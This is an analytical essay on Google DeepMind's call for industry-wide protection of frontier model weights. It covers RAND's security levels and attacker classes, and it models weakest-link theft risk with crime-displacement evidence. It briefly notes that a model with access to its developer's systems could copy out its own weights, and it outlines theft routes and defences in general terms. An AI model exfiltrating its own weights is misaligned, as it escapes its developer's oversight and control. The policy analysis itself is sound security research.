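# Google DeepMind's Call for Industry-Wide Security of AI Model Weights and the Collective-Action Problem

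## Stolen model weights and the levels of protection against theft

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They determine almost everything the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers and alter it. Security specialists call this unauthorised copying exfiltration. An outside hacker or an employee could do it. In principle, a model with access to its developer's computers could also send its own weights elsewhere.

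Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is one of the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, known as frontier developers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its published policy for severe risks from its models, recommends strong protection for the weights of models that can speed up or automate AI research. It adds that this protection does little for society unless the whole field provides it.

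### What a thief gets

Training uses data and computing power to produce a model's weights, a very large file of numbers. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organisation, put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost but needs enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

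A thief can also use the model without its safeguards. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse requests such as help with a nerve agent. Others are run by the developer, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for abuse. The developer's filters and monitoring don't cover a stolen copy. The copy still has the trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and training on harmful examples can undo them.

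Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a defence that remains more effective after the weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues report that this can work ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. It seems unlikely to help with a model that is good at AI research, since developers want that ability.

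Theft is therefore a different problem from misuse through a company's service. Someone who misuses a chatbot has to send each request to the developer's machines, so the developer can read the requests, check who the customer is and close the account. If a user finds a way around the model's refusals, the developer can fix it for everybody at once. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy, and nobody can recall it. The thief also lacks the legal, commercial and reputational reasons companies have to be cautious.

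The line between stealing weights and imitating a model is a little blurred, because RAND's list of attacks includes distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted gave even the strongest attackers only about a 50% chance of succeeding this way, and RAND warned that this could change very quickly.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

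The usual standard for weight protection comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report, which concentrates on weights partly because they can be guarded. The file is huge, and most people who use a model never need to read all of it, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

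The researchers found 38 ways to steal model weights, from leaked passwords to armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by the size of the operation and matched each class with a security level (SL) that should stop those attackers.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
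| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state |
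| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

A system at SL4 can probably stop *most standard* operations in its class, and RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than a hundred of those a year. A state that makes one company's weights a national priority belongs to the class above, which SL5 covers. The claim for SL5 is even weaker, since it requires only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations in that class. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach.

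The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each kind of attack against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. They gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of bribing an employee, and criminal syndicates 60% to 80%. They gave syndicates at most a 20% chance of planting a spy through the hiring process, and the top states more than 80%. An attack counted as successful if it was a useful step towards the weights, even if it did not obtain them. These figures are judgements rather than counts, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

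At SL2, a company applies standard security measures thoroughly. It keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, requires staff to log in with physical security keys before sensitive work, and records every sensitive interaction. SL2 does not address insider threats, which RAND ranks among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected way in. It gives fewer people access to the weights and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Staff who still have access can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

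SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware because RAND does not consider software alone sufficient against states. The company isolates the storage and physically limits how fast data can leave it, so large files take a long time to steal. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while the model is running.

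These measures are examples from what RAND calls benchmarks. Each level has a goal, which is the attacker it should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures that the experts judged to be the minimum for meeting that goal. RAND offers the benchmarks as information for security teams, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google adopts the goals but not the benchmarks. RAND gives pages of measures for SL3 and SL4, while Google gives one sentence for each about what the level "may include".

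This is reasonable because security measures go out of date and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about what would work at the top of the scale. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The drawback is that two companies can both report SL3 after doing quite different things. Google concedes that RAND did not design its scale for models that can do AI research, but uses it as the most helpful reference available.

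### When the stolen model can do AI research

Google's framework uses critical capability levels, which are thresholds of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. To set one, Google traces a foreseeable path to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to make that path possible. Several of the thresholds concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and two concern AI research.

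A model reaches the *research acceleration level* when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the *research automation level* when it can do all the work of any Google research team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

A developer could in principle test early whether a model can automate research, but can confirm research acceleration only after the model has been at work for a while, because acceleration is defined by the pace of progress. Google also puts no number on "substantially" in that definition. It does set alert thresholds meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level.

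Theft of such a model would be worse than theft of other dangerous models, such as one that is good at attacking computer networks. The network-attack model would give a thief a strong tool for one kind of job. The damage could be very large, but the tool would stay about as good as it was on the day of the theft, and defenders would have time to catch up. Google argues roughly this about cyberattacks, saying that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the harm, so the most expensive security is probably not warranted.

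Suppose the stolen model can do the work of an AI research team. The thief runs many copies of it, which carry out experiments, fix training code and design a better model for the thief to train. The new model is better at research than the stolen one, so the thief uses it to develop the next. After a few rounds, the thief has a model with abilities that the victim never had to test for or guard against. These may include the weapons and hacking abilities that the other critical capability levels are meant to detect, even if the stolen model had neither. Google worries that this could happen quickly, and that society might have no effective defence against AI systems that keep improving in hostile hands.

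The argument holds only if the thief has a lot of computing power. Running a stolen model takes little, but research takes a lot, because it involves many experiments and each new frontier model needs its own training run. Google states this condition, referring to an actor (or AI systems) "with adequate computational resources". It does not estimate how much is adequate or how fast the actor's AI capabilities would advance, so this part of the case rests on reasoning, not measurement. A small criminal gang with a stolen research model would have an excellent assistant but very little computing power to test its ideas. A state or a large company with its own data centres could do much more.

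This changes who the developer has to worry about. For biological and similar weapons, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-defended company. For AI research, nearly the reverse is true. Those who would gain most own large data centres, and many of them are the states at the top of RAND's scale. The thief may not be the one who uses the weights, however, since a poorer thief could sell them to a richer one or post them online.

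A second limit applies mainly to the research acceleration level. Google expects the speed-up at that level to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods, so the weights alone are less valuable to a thief. This seems less reassuring at the research automation level, where the model can by definition do a whole team's work, presumably including rebuilding the missing tools.

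*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of know-how, distinguishes such theft from the theft of weights. Stolen weights ordinarily give a thief a working model at once, with no research needed. Stolen know-how, such as a better training method, does not include a working model, but it can improve successive generations of models for a thief who has the computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it. The weights of a model that automates research would blur this distinction, because they would give the thief both a working model and much of the engineering talent. Computing power and data would still be in short supply.

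### What protection costs

Strong security is expensive. According to Bengio and colleagues, closing the present gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and some of the work, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for public funding for measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of the group work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, as they disclose, but the argument does not depend on that interest, because a company's customers will mostly never see the protection it buys against a foreign intelligence service.

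The effect on research is harder to estimate. Researchers want to inspect a model, retrain it, compare versions and fix failures quickly, and most restrictions on access hinder this work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data, which some thought would barely affect legitimate use and others thought would ruin it. RAND thinks well-designed interfaces can ease much of the conflict over access, but it expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do. Protecting know-how as well would intrude further on people's working lives. The upper levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe include isolated facilities and restrictions on where researchers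 may travel.

Google calls the burdens of these restrictions "innovation costs" and weighs them openly. It judges them too high for models that help with cyberattacks, accepts SL3 but nothing stricter at the research acceleration level, and accepts SL4 only at the research automation level. The restrictions would probably be most disruptive at that last level, because a developer with a model that can do its researchers' work will want to run many copies of it constantly for its own research.

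## What Google DeepMind says about adoption by the whole industry

Google accepts the drawbacks of SL4 for models that automate research, but adds that the rest of the field has to adopt the same protection. It makes this point in three places, in different words, in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was the newest of the four versions listed on Google DeepMind's website in July 2026.

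### The three statements in version 3.1

Google makes its most general statement in the overview, on page 2, where it calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good". Economists use this term for a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use doesn't reduce, such as clean air. Google doesn't define the term, but it fits well enough, because if dangerous models stay out of the wrong hands, everyone is safer, including companies that spent nothing on security. Google then says the social value of certain protective measures is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied to frontier AI models reaching critical capabilities". It adds that its own use of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

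The overview doesn't list these measures, but weight security must be one of them, because Google returns to the point on page 11, when it introduces its recommended security levels in the framework's section on misuse. Google describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models at the threshold. It may adjust a level if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security, since stronger protection would then achieve little, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It says the recommendations will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and will otherwise be "of limited social utility".

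This caveat is in the section on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The thresholds for AI research are in a separate section, which includes the caveat only through a footnote on page 15. The footnote applies "the same caveats" to the research thresholds as to the misuse thresholds. The plural covers both the remark about limited social utility and the possible adjustments to the levels.

In the table of research thresholds, Google recommends SL4 for the research automation level but emphasises that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The entries for the research acceleration level and the misuse thresholds include no similar statement. Google's caveat about industry-wide adoption applies to every security level it recommends, but Google includes it in the recommendation itself only for research automation, where the protection costs the most.

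The wordings also differ in strength. Suppose five developers have models that can automate research, and four of them protect the weights at SL4. If the social value of their security is "significantly reduced", the four have still achieved something, such as leaving thieves with fewer places to steal from. If the recommendations are "only" effective when the entire field applies them, the four have achieved almost nothing for society, though "limited social utility" in the same sentence softens this claim. Google doesn't choose between the two claims or offer evidence for either. Which one is closer to the truth depends largely on how easily a thief can steal from the fifth developer instead.

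Google also doesn't make clear who has to take part. It doesn't define "relevant organizations" or "the entire frontier AI field", or say whether either includes a company six months behind the leaders. The best clue is the overview's reference to models "reaching critical capabilities", which suggests that a developer becomes relevant once it has a model over the threshold. In that case, the first developer to automate its research would for a while be the only relevant one, and weak security at other companies couldn't undo the benefit of its own security.

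### The reasons for SL3 and SL4

Google recommends SL3 at the research acceleration level because a thief's faster progress could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, perhaps for a long time.

Google does not recommend a higher level of security because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". In an AI laboratory, a research model might work with the company's private code, its records of past experiments, the software that assigns jobs to thousands of chips, and the researchers who check the results, none of which a thief would get by copying only the weights.

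The argument seems right about a thief who starts from nothing. But a rival laboratory or a state AI programme would probably have its own code, records and researchers. Fitting the stolen model into a different set of tools would delay it, though perhaps not for long. Google doesn't estimate how much of the speed-up a thief could get from the weights alone, so it is hard to say how much the argument should lower the level of protection.

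At the research automation level, Google recommends "exceptional security" because of the rapid improvement described earlier, which it says "could be catastrophic" if society has no effective defence. It doesn't use the workflow argument at this level.

Google's example measures for SL3 are hardened infrastructure, barriers to data leaving the system, and controls that stop any one person from reaching the weights on their own. For SL4, it adds isolation of the weights, better-protected data centres and fewer points that an attacker could reach.

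Google doesn't mention other developers in its reasons for SL4. Those reasons concern what a thief could do with the weights, and they would apply equally if Google were the only company with such a model. In its recommendation, Google calls for the whole field to adopt SL4 but gives no separate argument for this. The most likely explanation is that a developer that adopted SL4 alone could fall behind its competitors, since SL4 is the only level for which Google accepts substantial harm to innovation. This is an inference, because Google writes about the benefit to society and never about its competitive position.

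### How the wording changed between 2024 and 2026

Google has published four versions of the framework in just under two years. The statement about the rest of the field first appeared in version 2.0, and Google removed the statement's most contentious clause seven months later.

| Version | The rest of the field | Security for the two research thresholds | Putting development on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
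| 1.0, May 2024 | No statement | No level assigned | Google "would" do this or add other protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Limited benefit unless all take part; Google's own adoption "may depend" on others | SL3 and SL4 | A response plan "may involve" it |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Limited benefit unless all take part | SL3 and SL4 | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Limited benefit unless all take part | SL3 and SL4, with a stronger set of basic measures | Not mentioned |

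In version 1.0, Google used its own security scale, which ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which people generally could not access the weights at all. Google considered level 4 roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5. It left assigning levels to capability thresholds for later, and it did not yet address what other developers should do.

In version 2.0, Google adopted RAND's scale, recommended SL3 and SL4 for the two research thresholds, and added that the protection would do society little good unless everyone provided it. Google has never recommended strong security for research models without this qualification.

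Google's earlier position also went further than its current one. Google wrote that the measures "should be understood as recommendations for the industry collectively" and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Those protocols include testing models for dangerous abilities and preparing safeguards, as well as securing weights. Read literally, this condition reserved Google's right not to follow its own safety policy if its competitors had nothing similar.

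Google DeepMind was more encouraging in its public announcement, a blog post from the same day titled *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). There it calls the security of advanced AI a "collective-action problem" and a responsibility shared by all leading developers. It asks all frontier developers to strengthen security together and speed up work on common industry standards, because the necessary security will take time to build. The post doesn't mention that Google's own adoption might depend on anyone else's.

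In a collective-action problem, everyone in a group would usually be better off if all of them did something, but each has a reason not to do it, or at least not to do it alone. Google DeepMind explains only why joint action would be better, saying that one developer's security loses much of its social value if others don't have it. It doesn't say that developers have an incentive to hold back. That separate claim may well be true, but it needs evidence about the costs and benefits to each company.

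In version 3.0, Google deleted the clause about its own adoption. Instead of calling the measures recommendations for the industry collectively, it wrote that they "are most effective when adopted by industry as a whole". It also changed its description of the protocols from "recommended approach" to "approach". All three changes make the overview read more like a company's policy for itself and less like a proposal to the industry. Google kept the caveat about limited social utility word for word.

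Google gave no reason for the deletion in its announcement. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote about manipulation, models that resist their operators, and better risk assessment. They said Google would keep working with others across industry, academia and government, but they didn't mention weight security across the field. Google didn't mention it when it updated the post for version 3.1 either.

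Some dependence on other developers returned elsewhere in version 3.0. In version 2.0, Google had said it might adjust a security level if a model was much like other widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, Google replaced this condition about harm with one about security, changing the comparison to public models "that have weaker security applied". The same version added a rule that lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

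The language on halting development weakened in stages. In version 1.0, Google said that if a model reached the warning stage before suitable protection was ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. Even this wasn't an unconditional promise to stop, because Google could implement additional protocols instead. In version 2.0, Google said only that its response "may involve" a hold until adequate protection was available. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold.

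Part of the idea survives in the rules for accepting risk. In version 3.1, Google says that a model at a research threshold is acceptable for further development or deployment if its safeguards and security are adequate. Further development doesn't require safeguards on how people use the model, but it does require weight security, so weak security could still stop development in principle. Version 3.1 is slightly firmer on this point than 3.0, where Google introduced these conditions with "for example". But Google no longer says what it would do with a model that failed the conditions, and it decides for itself whether a model meets them.

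Google also changed the point at which its strongest recommendations begin to apply. In version 1.0, the lower research threshold covered a model that could significantly speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. In version 2.0, it covered a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. Since version 3.0, the model must actually have been used this way, and the threshold no longer specifies a numerical speedup.

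This change is significant for protection against theft because a thief cares about what a model can do, whether or not its owner has used it that way yet. A developer could train an excellent research model and see no faster progress for the first few months. Under the present definition, the model wouldn't yet have reached the level for which Google recommends SL3, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief as they would be later. Google's alert thresholds reduce this gap, but they lead first to an assessment and a response plan, which need not include SL3 straight away.

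Version 3.1 did not change the statements about the field, but it raised the security level for misuse thresholds from SL2 to a new level, SL2+. This level adds measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 and SL4 build on SL2+, so they also became somewhat stronger.

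### Where Google's models stand

By Google's account, it doesn't yet have a model that calls for SL3 or SL4 on these grounds. The most recent evidence concerns Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists with the date 13 October 2026. In assessing the risks from AI research, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of this research while humans remain involved.

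The two findings are compatible because speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by less. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, and a model makes the coding five times as fast. The coding now takes 8 days and the project 68, so the project goes only about one and a half times as fast. If running experiments on scarce chips takes most of the remaining time, even instant coding wouldn't help much more. Google could therefore automate much of its programming and still fall short of the doubling it gave as an example in version 2.0.

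A lot depends on the word "significant", however, and Google has published no figure for it since it dropped that example. Google also has unusual freedom in how it measures. For weapons or hacking, a developer has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. Google says it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge the research thresholds partly from its own rate of progress. This is sensible, since a laboratory's real output is better evidence than an artificial test, but it means the most important evidence is inside the company, where outsiders can't easily check it.

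### Claim, recommendation, condition or excuse

In its statement, Google might be describing who benefits from security, telling other developers what to do, making its own conduct depend on theirs, or preparing an excuse for doing less.

The text of version 3.1 clearly supports the first of these. Both the overview and the caveat are about results, specifically what happens to the value of security to society when only some developers provide it. Google doesn't claim that strong security would be useless to the company itself, which has trade secrets to protect, and it says that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than the framework recommends.

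Google also recommends its security levels to other developers, describing them as the minimum that the field "should" apply and saying that the field "must" take on SL4. But the framework sets no date for other developers to comply, provides no way to check whether they have, and proposes no law or agreement that would bind them. The February 2025 post comes closest to a plan by calling for common standards, but it doesn't say who should write them.

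It is less clear whether Google makes its own conduct conditional on what other developers do. In version 2.0 it plainly kept that option open, though the wording was "may depend" and not "will depend". Version 3.0 deleted that sentence, and it is also absent from version 3.1. The SL4 entry is ambiguous, because "but emphasize that this must be taken on" by the whole field could mean that others must do it too, or that Google won't do it alone. The first meaning seems more natural after the deletion. Still, Google can adjust its recommended levels in response to other developers' weaker security, which leaves it some room to do less if they do. Overall, Google seems to reserve discretion, and its rivals' conduct is one factor it may consider.

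Calling the statement an excuse makes a claim about Google's motives that the text can't prove or disprove. Some evidence suggests it isn't one. Google removed the clause that would have been most useful as an excuse, and in April 2026 it raised its security levels for misuse while still saying such levels do little good unless everyone adopts them. It also says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

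Google has never promised to apply SL4 regardless of what others do, and outsiders would find it hard to object if it applied less. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the stronger security for misuse but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. It notes that Google doesn't say who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when its own teams disagree. In version 2.0, Google had at least named the internal councils that might review its response plans.

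Google's 2025 statement would be tested if Google had a model that could automate research while other developers with similar models had weaker security than SL4. If Google applied SL4 anyway, the statement would have been a description and a recommendation. If it matched its rivals' weaker security and cited the limited social utility of doing more, the statement would have served as an excuse, whatever Google meant by it at the time. Based on the findings for Gemini 4 Argon, Google had not yet faced that choice in October 2026.

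## Why theft from one developer can undo the security of the others

Google doesn't spell out why its recommended security levels would do so little for society unless the whole field applied them. The most natural argument for the claim has four premises:

1. Several developers have models of similar capability.
2. A thief gains about as much from any one of these models as from any other.
3. Thieves can choose which developer to steal from.
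4. The first theft does most of the harm.

If all of this is true, one developer's extra security lowers the total risk only a little. Suppose Google protects an automated AI researcher at SL4 while a rival keeps an equally good one at SL2. A foreign intelligence service that can't get into Google's systems can steal the rival's model instead and get roughly what it wanted. Google still has its trade secrets, but everyone else is in about as much danger as if the spies had stolen Google's model.

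The argument is weaker if one developer is far ahead of the others, or if its rivals' models would be much less useful to a thief. If several developers have equally useful models, how much one developer's security achieves depends on how thieves respond to it and how much more harm further thefts could do once somebody has a copy.

### Goods that depend on the weakest participant

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine into a shared benefit. The economist Hal Varian applied the distinction to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using city walls to explain it. If a wall's strength depends on all its builders' work, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and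 only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort.

Suppose one participant makes an effort of 9 and another an effort of 2. The sum is 11, the best effort is 9 and the weakest link is 2. If the stronger participant goes from 9 to 10, the sum and the best effort both rise by one, but the weakest link stays at 2 until the weaker participant does more. A shared benefit that depends on the weakest link is called a weakest-link good.

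Of the three, the weakest link is the closest to weight theft, since a thief needs only one copy from one company. The sum of efforts fits poorly, because Google can't make up for a rival's careless passwords by improving its own security. The best effort fits even worse, as it would suit something like a new defence against AI-designed weapons, which one developer could invent and everyone could use.

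The analogy of a shared wall isn't perfect, because each AI developer has its own wall around its own model, and an attacker who gets over one is still outside the others. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) modelled a closer case, the weakest-target game, in which the attacker always breaks into whichever participant has the lowest protection and leaves the rest unharmed. One of their examples is a spammer who needs some computers to send messages from and doesn't care whose they are.

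A weight thief may choose a target in the same way, as in the weakest-target game, but the harm spreads as it does with a weakest-link good. People with better protection escape when a spammer takes over a neighbour's computer. But if a hostile state steals a research model from one of Google's rivals, Google still faces a state that has such a model, even though it kept its own weights secure.

A good objection to weakest-link reasoning about computer security in general is that it predicts far more harm than people suffer. Most internet users go unharmed each year, though many have poor security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, explains this by the economics of mass attacks. An attacker who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally be able to get into that person's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more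 than the information is worth. Attackers who target everyone at once therefore need attacks that are profitable on average, and many attacks are not.

Frontier developers can take little comfort from this explanation, because there are only a few of them and a state has the resources to study each one in great detail.

### Five developers and independent attacks

Some numbers make the argument easier to check. The ones below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

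Suppose there are n developers, and p₁ is the chance that thieves steal the first developer's weights in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Suppose also that the attacks are independent, so that a theft from one developer makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every developer gets through the year safely is then the product of their separate chances of doing so. The chance P of at least one theft is whatever remains:

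P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five developers each face an independent 20% chance of theft, the chance that all of them escape is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 32.8%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 67.2%.

If one developer improves its security enough to cut its own chance of theft from 20% to 2%, the total risk falls to 59.9%. That developer has removed nine-tenths of its own risk, probably at great expense, but only about a ninth of the total. If all five developers do the same, the total falls to 9.6%.

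All five developers make the same improvement, but each upgrade lowers the total by more than the one before. The first lowers it by about 7 percentage points, the second by 9, the third by 11, the fourth by 14 and the last by 17, from 26.2% to 9.6%.

If only the first theft counts, a developer's security makes a difference only in years when nobody else loses their weights. Four poorly protected rivals all avoid theft in just 41% of years, so a developer that cuts its own risk by 18 percentage points lowers the chance of any theft by only about 7 points (41% of 18). If the four rivals are well protected, they all avoid theft in 92% of years, and the same cut lowers that chance by about 17 points.

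If the chances stay the same from year to year, the same figures put the average wait for the first theft at about a year and a half when nobody has upgraded. One upgrade adds only about two months. The wait is almost four years with four upgrades and more than ten with five, so most of the extra time society would have to prepare comes from the last developer's upgrade.

The risk of theft also rises with the number of developers. If ten developers each had an independent 20% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 89.3%. Varian adds an economic reason to expect weaker security in larger groups. If everyone values a weakest-link good equally, its level depends on the participant with the highest cost of effort, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high.

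Independence is probably the least realistic assumption here. Developers use much of the same hardware and software, so one undiscovered flaw could expose several of them together. In the extreme case, an attack that works on one developer with ordinary security works on all of them. The chance of at least one theft would then be 20% instead of 67.2%, but it would stay at 20% until all five had upgraded.

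### One attacker who picks the easiest target

The formula also assumes that someone attacks every developer, however good its security is. Suppose instead that a single attacker makes one attempt a year, on the easiest target of the five. The total risk is then the highest of the five individual risks, which starts at 20%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the total stays at 20% because the attacker goes to one of the other four. The total falls only when all five have improved their security.

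An attacker with the resources for two attempts a year would try the two easiest developers. The table shows all three cases.

| Developers that have upgraded | Independent attacks on all five | One attempt on the easiest target | Attempts on the two easiest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 20% | 36% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 39.8% | 20% | 36% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 20% | 21.6% |
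| 5 | 9.6% | 2% | 4% |

The useful comparison is how each column falls as developers upgrade, not the levels themselves, because the first column includes more attacks. If attacks are independent, every upgrade helps, and later ones help more. If one attacker picks the easiest target, the whole benefit comes only when the last developer upgrades.

These two patterns correspond fairly well to the milder and stronger versions of Google's claim. The milder version fits independent attacks. The stronger version, that adoption works only if it is universal, holds when an attacker reliably finds the weakest developer and can make only a few attempts.

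If a persistent attacker moves on to another developer after each failure and eventually tries all five, the risk is again that shown in the first column. An upgrade by one developer alone therefore does more against a persistent attacker than against one who tries only the easiest target, though the persistent attacker is more dangerous.

### How often thieves move on

Thieves who meet good security may move to a less protected target, which criminologists call displacement. If they usually gave up instead, one developer's upgrade would prevent thefts even while its rivals' security stayed weak. There are no data on displacement for model weights, but the large body of research on other crimes doesn't support the assumption that thieves always move on.

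Car theft in Britain comes closest to the pattern Google worries about. From 1970, all new cars sold there had to have steering column locks. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly the same because thieves switched to older cars without the locks. *Step 49*, part of an American guide for crime analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains. The displacement may not have lasted, since the locks eventually seem to have reduced thefts by people who only wanted a car for a short time.

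The guide also describes a contrasting case, in which thefts of other vehicles did not replace most of the motorbike thefts that were prevented. After Germany brought in motorcycle helmet laws in 1980, anyone who stole a motorbike without bringing a helmet was easy to spot. Motorbike thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts rose for a while but ended below their 1980 level.

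The difference seems to be how good the substitute is. An old car does most of what a new one does. But a bicycle is a poor replacement for a motorbike, especially for the young men who made up most of the thieves, and a car is harder to steal than a motorbike.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) measured a case in which only some of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. Lojack is a small radio tracker that helps police find stolen cars. Ford installed it in certain models in four Mexican states and advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Their risk of theft fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, roughly a fifth of the number prevented. The study found no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, which makes sense if they were stealing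 to supply parts for particular cars.

At the Mexican rate, if one of the five developers in the example cut its chance of theft by 18 points, 18% of that risk would move to the other four. Each of their chances would rise from 20% to about 20.8%, and the chance of at least one theft would fall to 61.5% instead of 59.9%. About 88% of the risk would have to move to cancel the benefit of the upgrade completely. The lone upgrade achieves little mainly because the other four developers are still vulnerable, and displacement at the Mexican rate makes this only slightly worse.

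But model theft could easily be displaced more than car theft was in Mexico. If two models are equally good at AI research, a thief gives up less by switching between them than a British car thief gave up by taking an older car. Distance is also no obstacle to a hacker, while a car thief in Mexico had to operate in another state.

#### When protection helps the neighbours

Lojack had a different effect in the United States. Nothing on an American car showed whether it had a tracker, so thieves couldn't avoid the protected ones. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was present, and more modestly in the rest of the state. Buyers received less than 10% of the device's total benefit to society, and the rest went to others, including car owners without Lojack.

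The same device pushed some theft onto other car owners in Mexico but protected other owners in America, mainly because thieves could tell which cars had it in Mexico but not in America. This suggests AI developers should perhaps be vague about which of them has the best security. An outsider can't easily tell how well a company protects its weights, and a policy that only names a security level reveals little.

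I doubt that secrecy would work as well for weights, though.

A careful intelligence service can probe several companies before choosing a target. The American benefit also came from a tracker that could lead the police to a stolen car, but nobody can track a copied file and take it back. A well-defended developer could still help other developers by catching an intruder and warning them about the method.

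*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by making it harder or less rewarding. Displacement of crime was uncommon, and when it occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. Sometimes the benefits spread to targets outside the project instead.

This is strong evidence against assuming that displacement always happens, but it applies less to states that want AI models. Many ordinary offenders act on impulse and give up when the easy opportunity disappears, but an intelligence agency with a hundred specialists and a year to work is unlikely to give up so easily. In Varian's model of one attacker against one defender, the attacker gives up if the cost of attacking, as a share of the prize's value, is higher than the cost of defending, as a share of what the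 defender could lose. A state that expects a research model to decide its place in the world would value the prize very highly.

#### Evidence from fraud and computer crime

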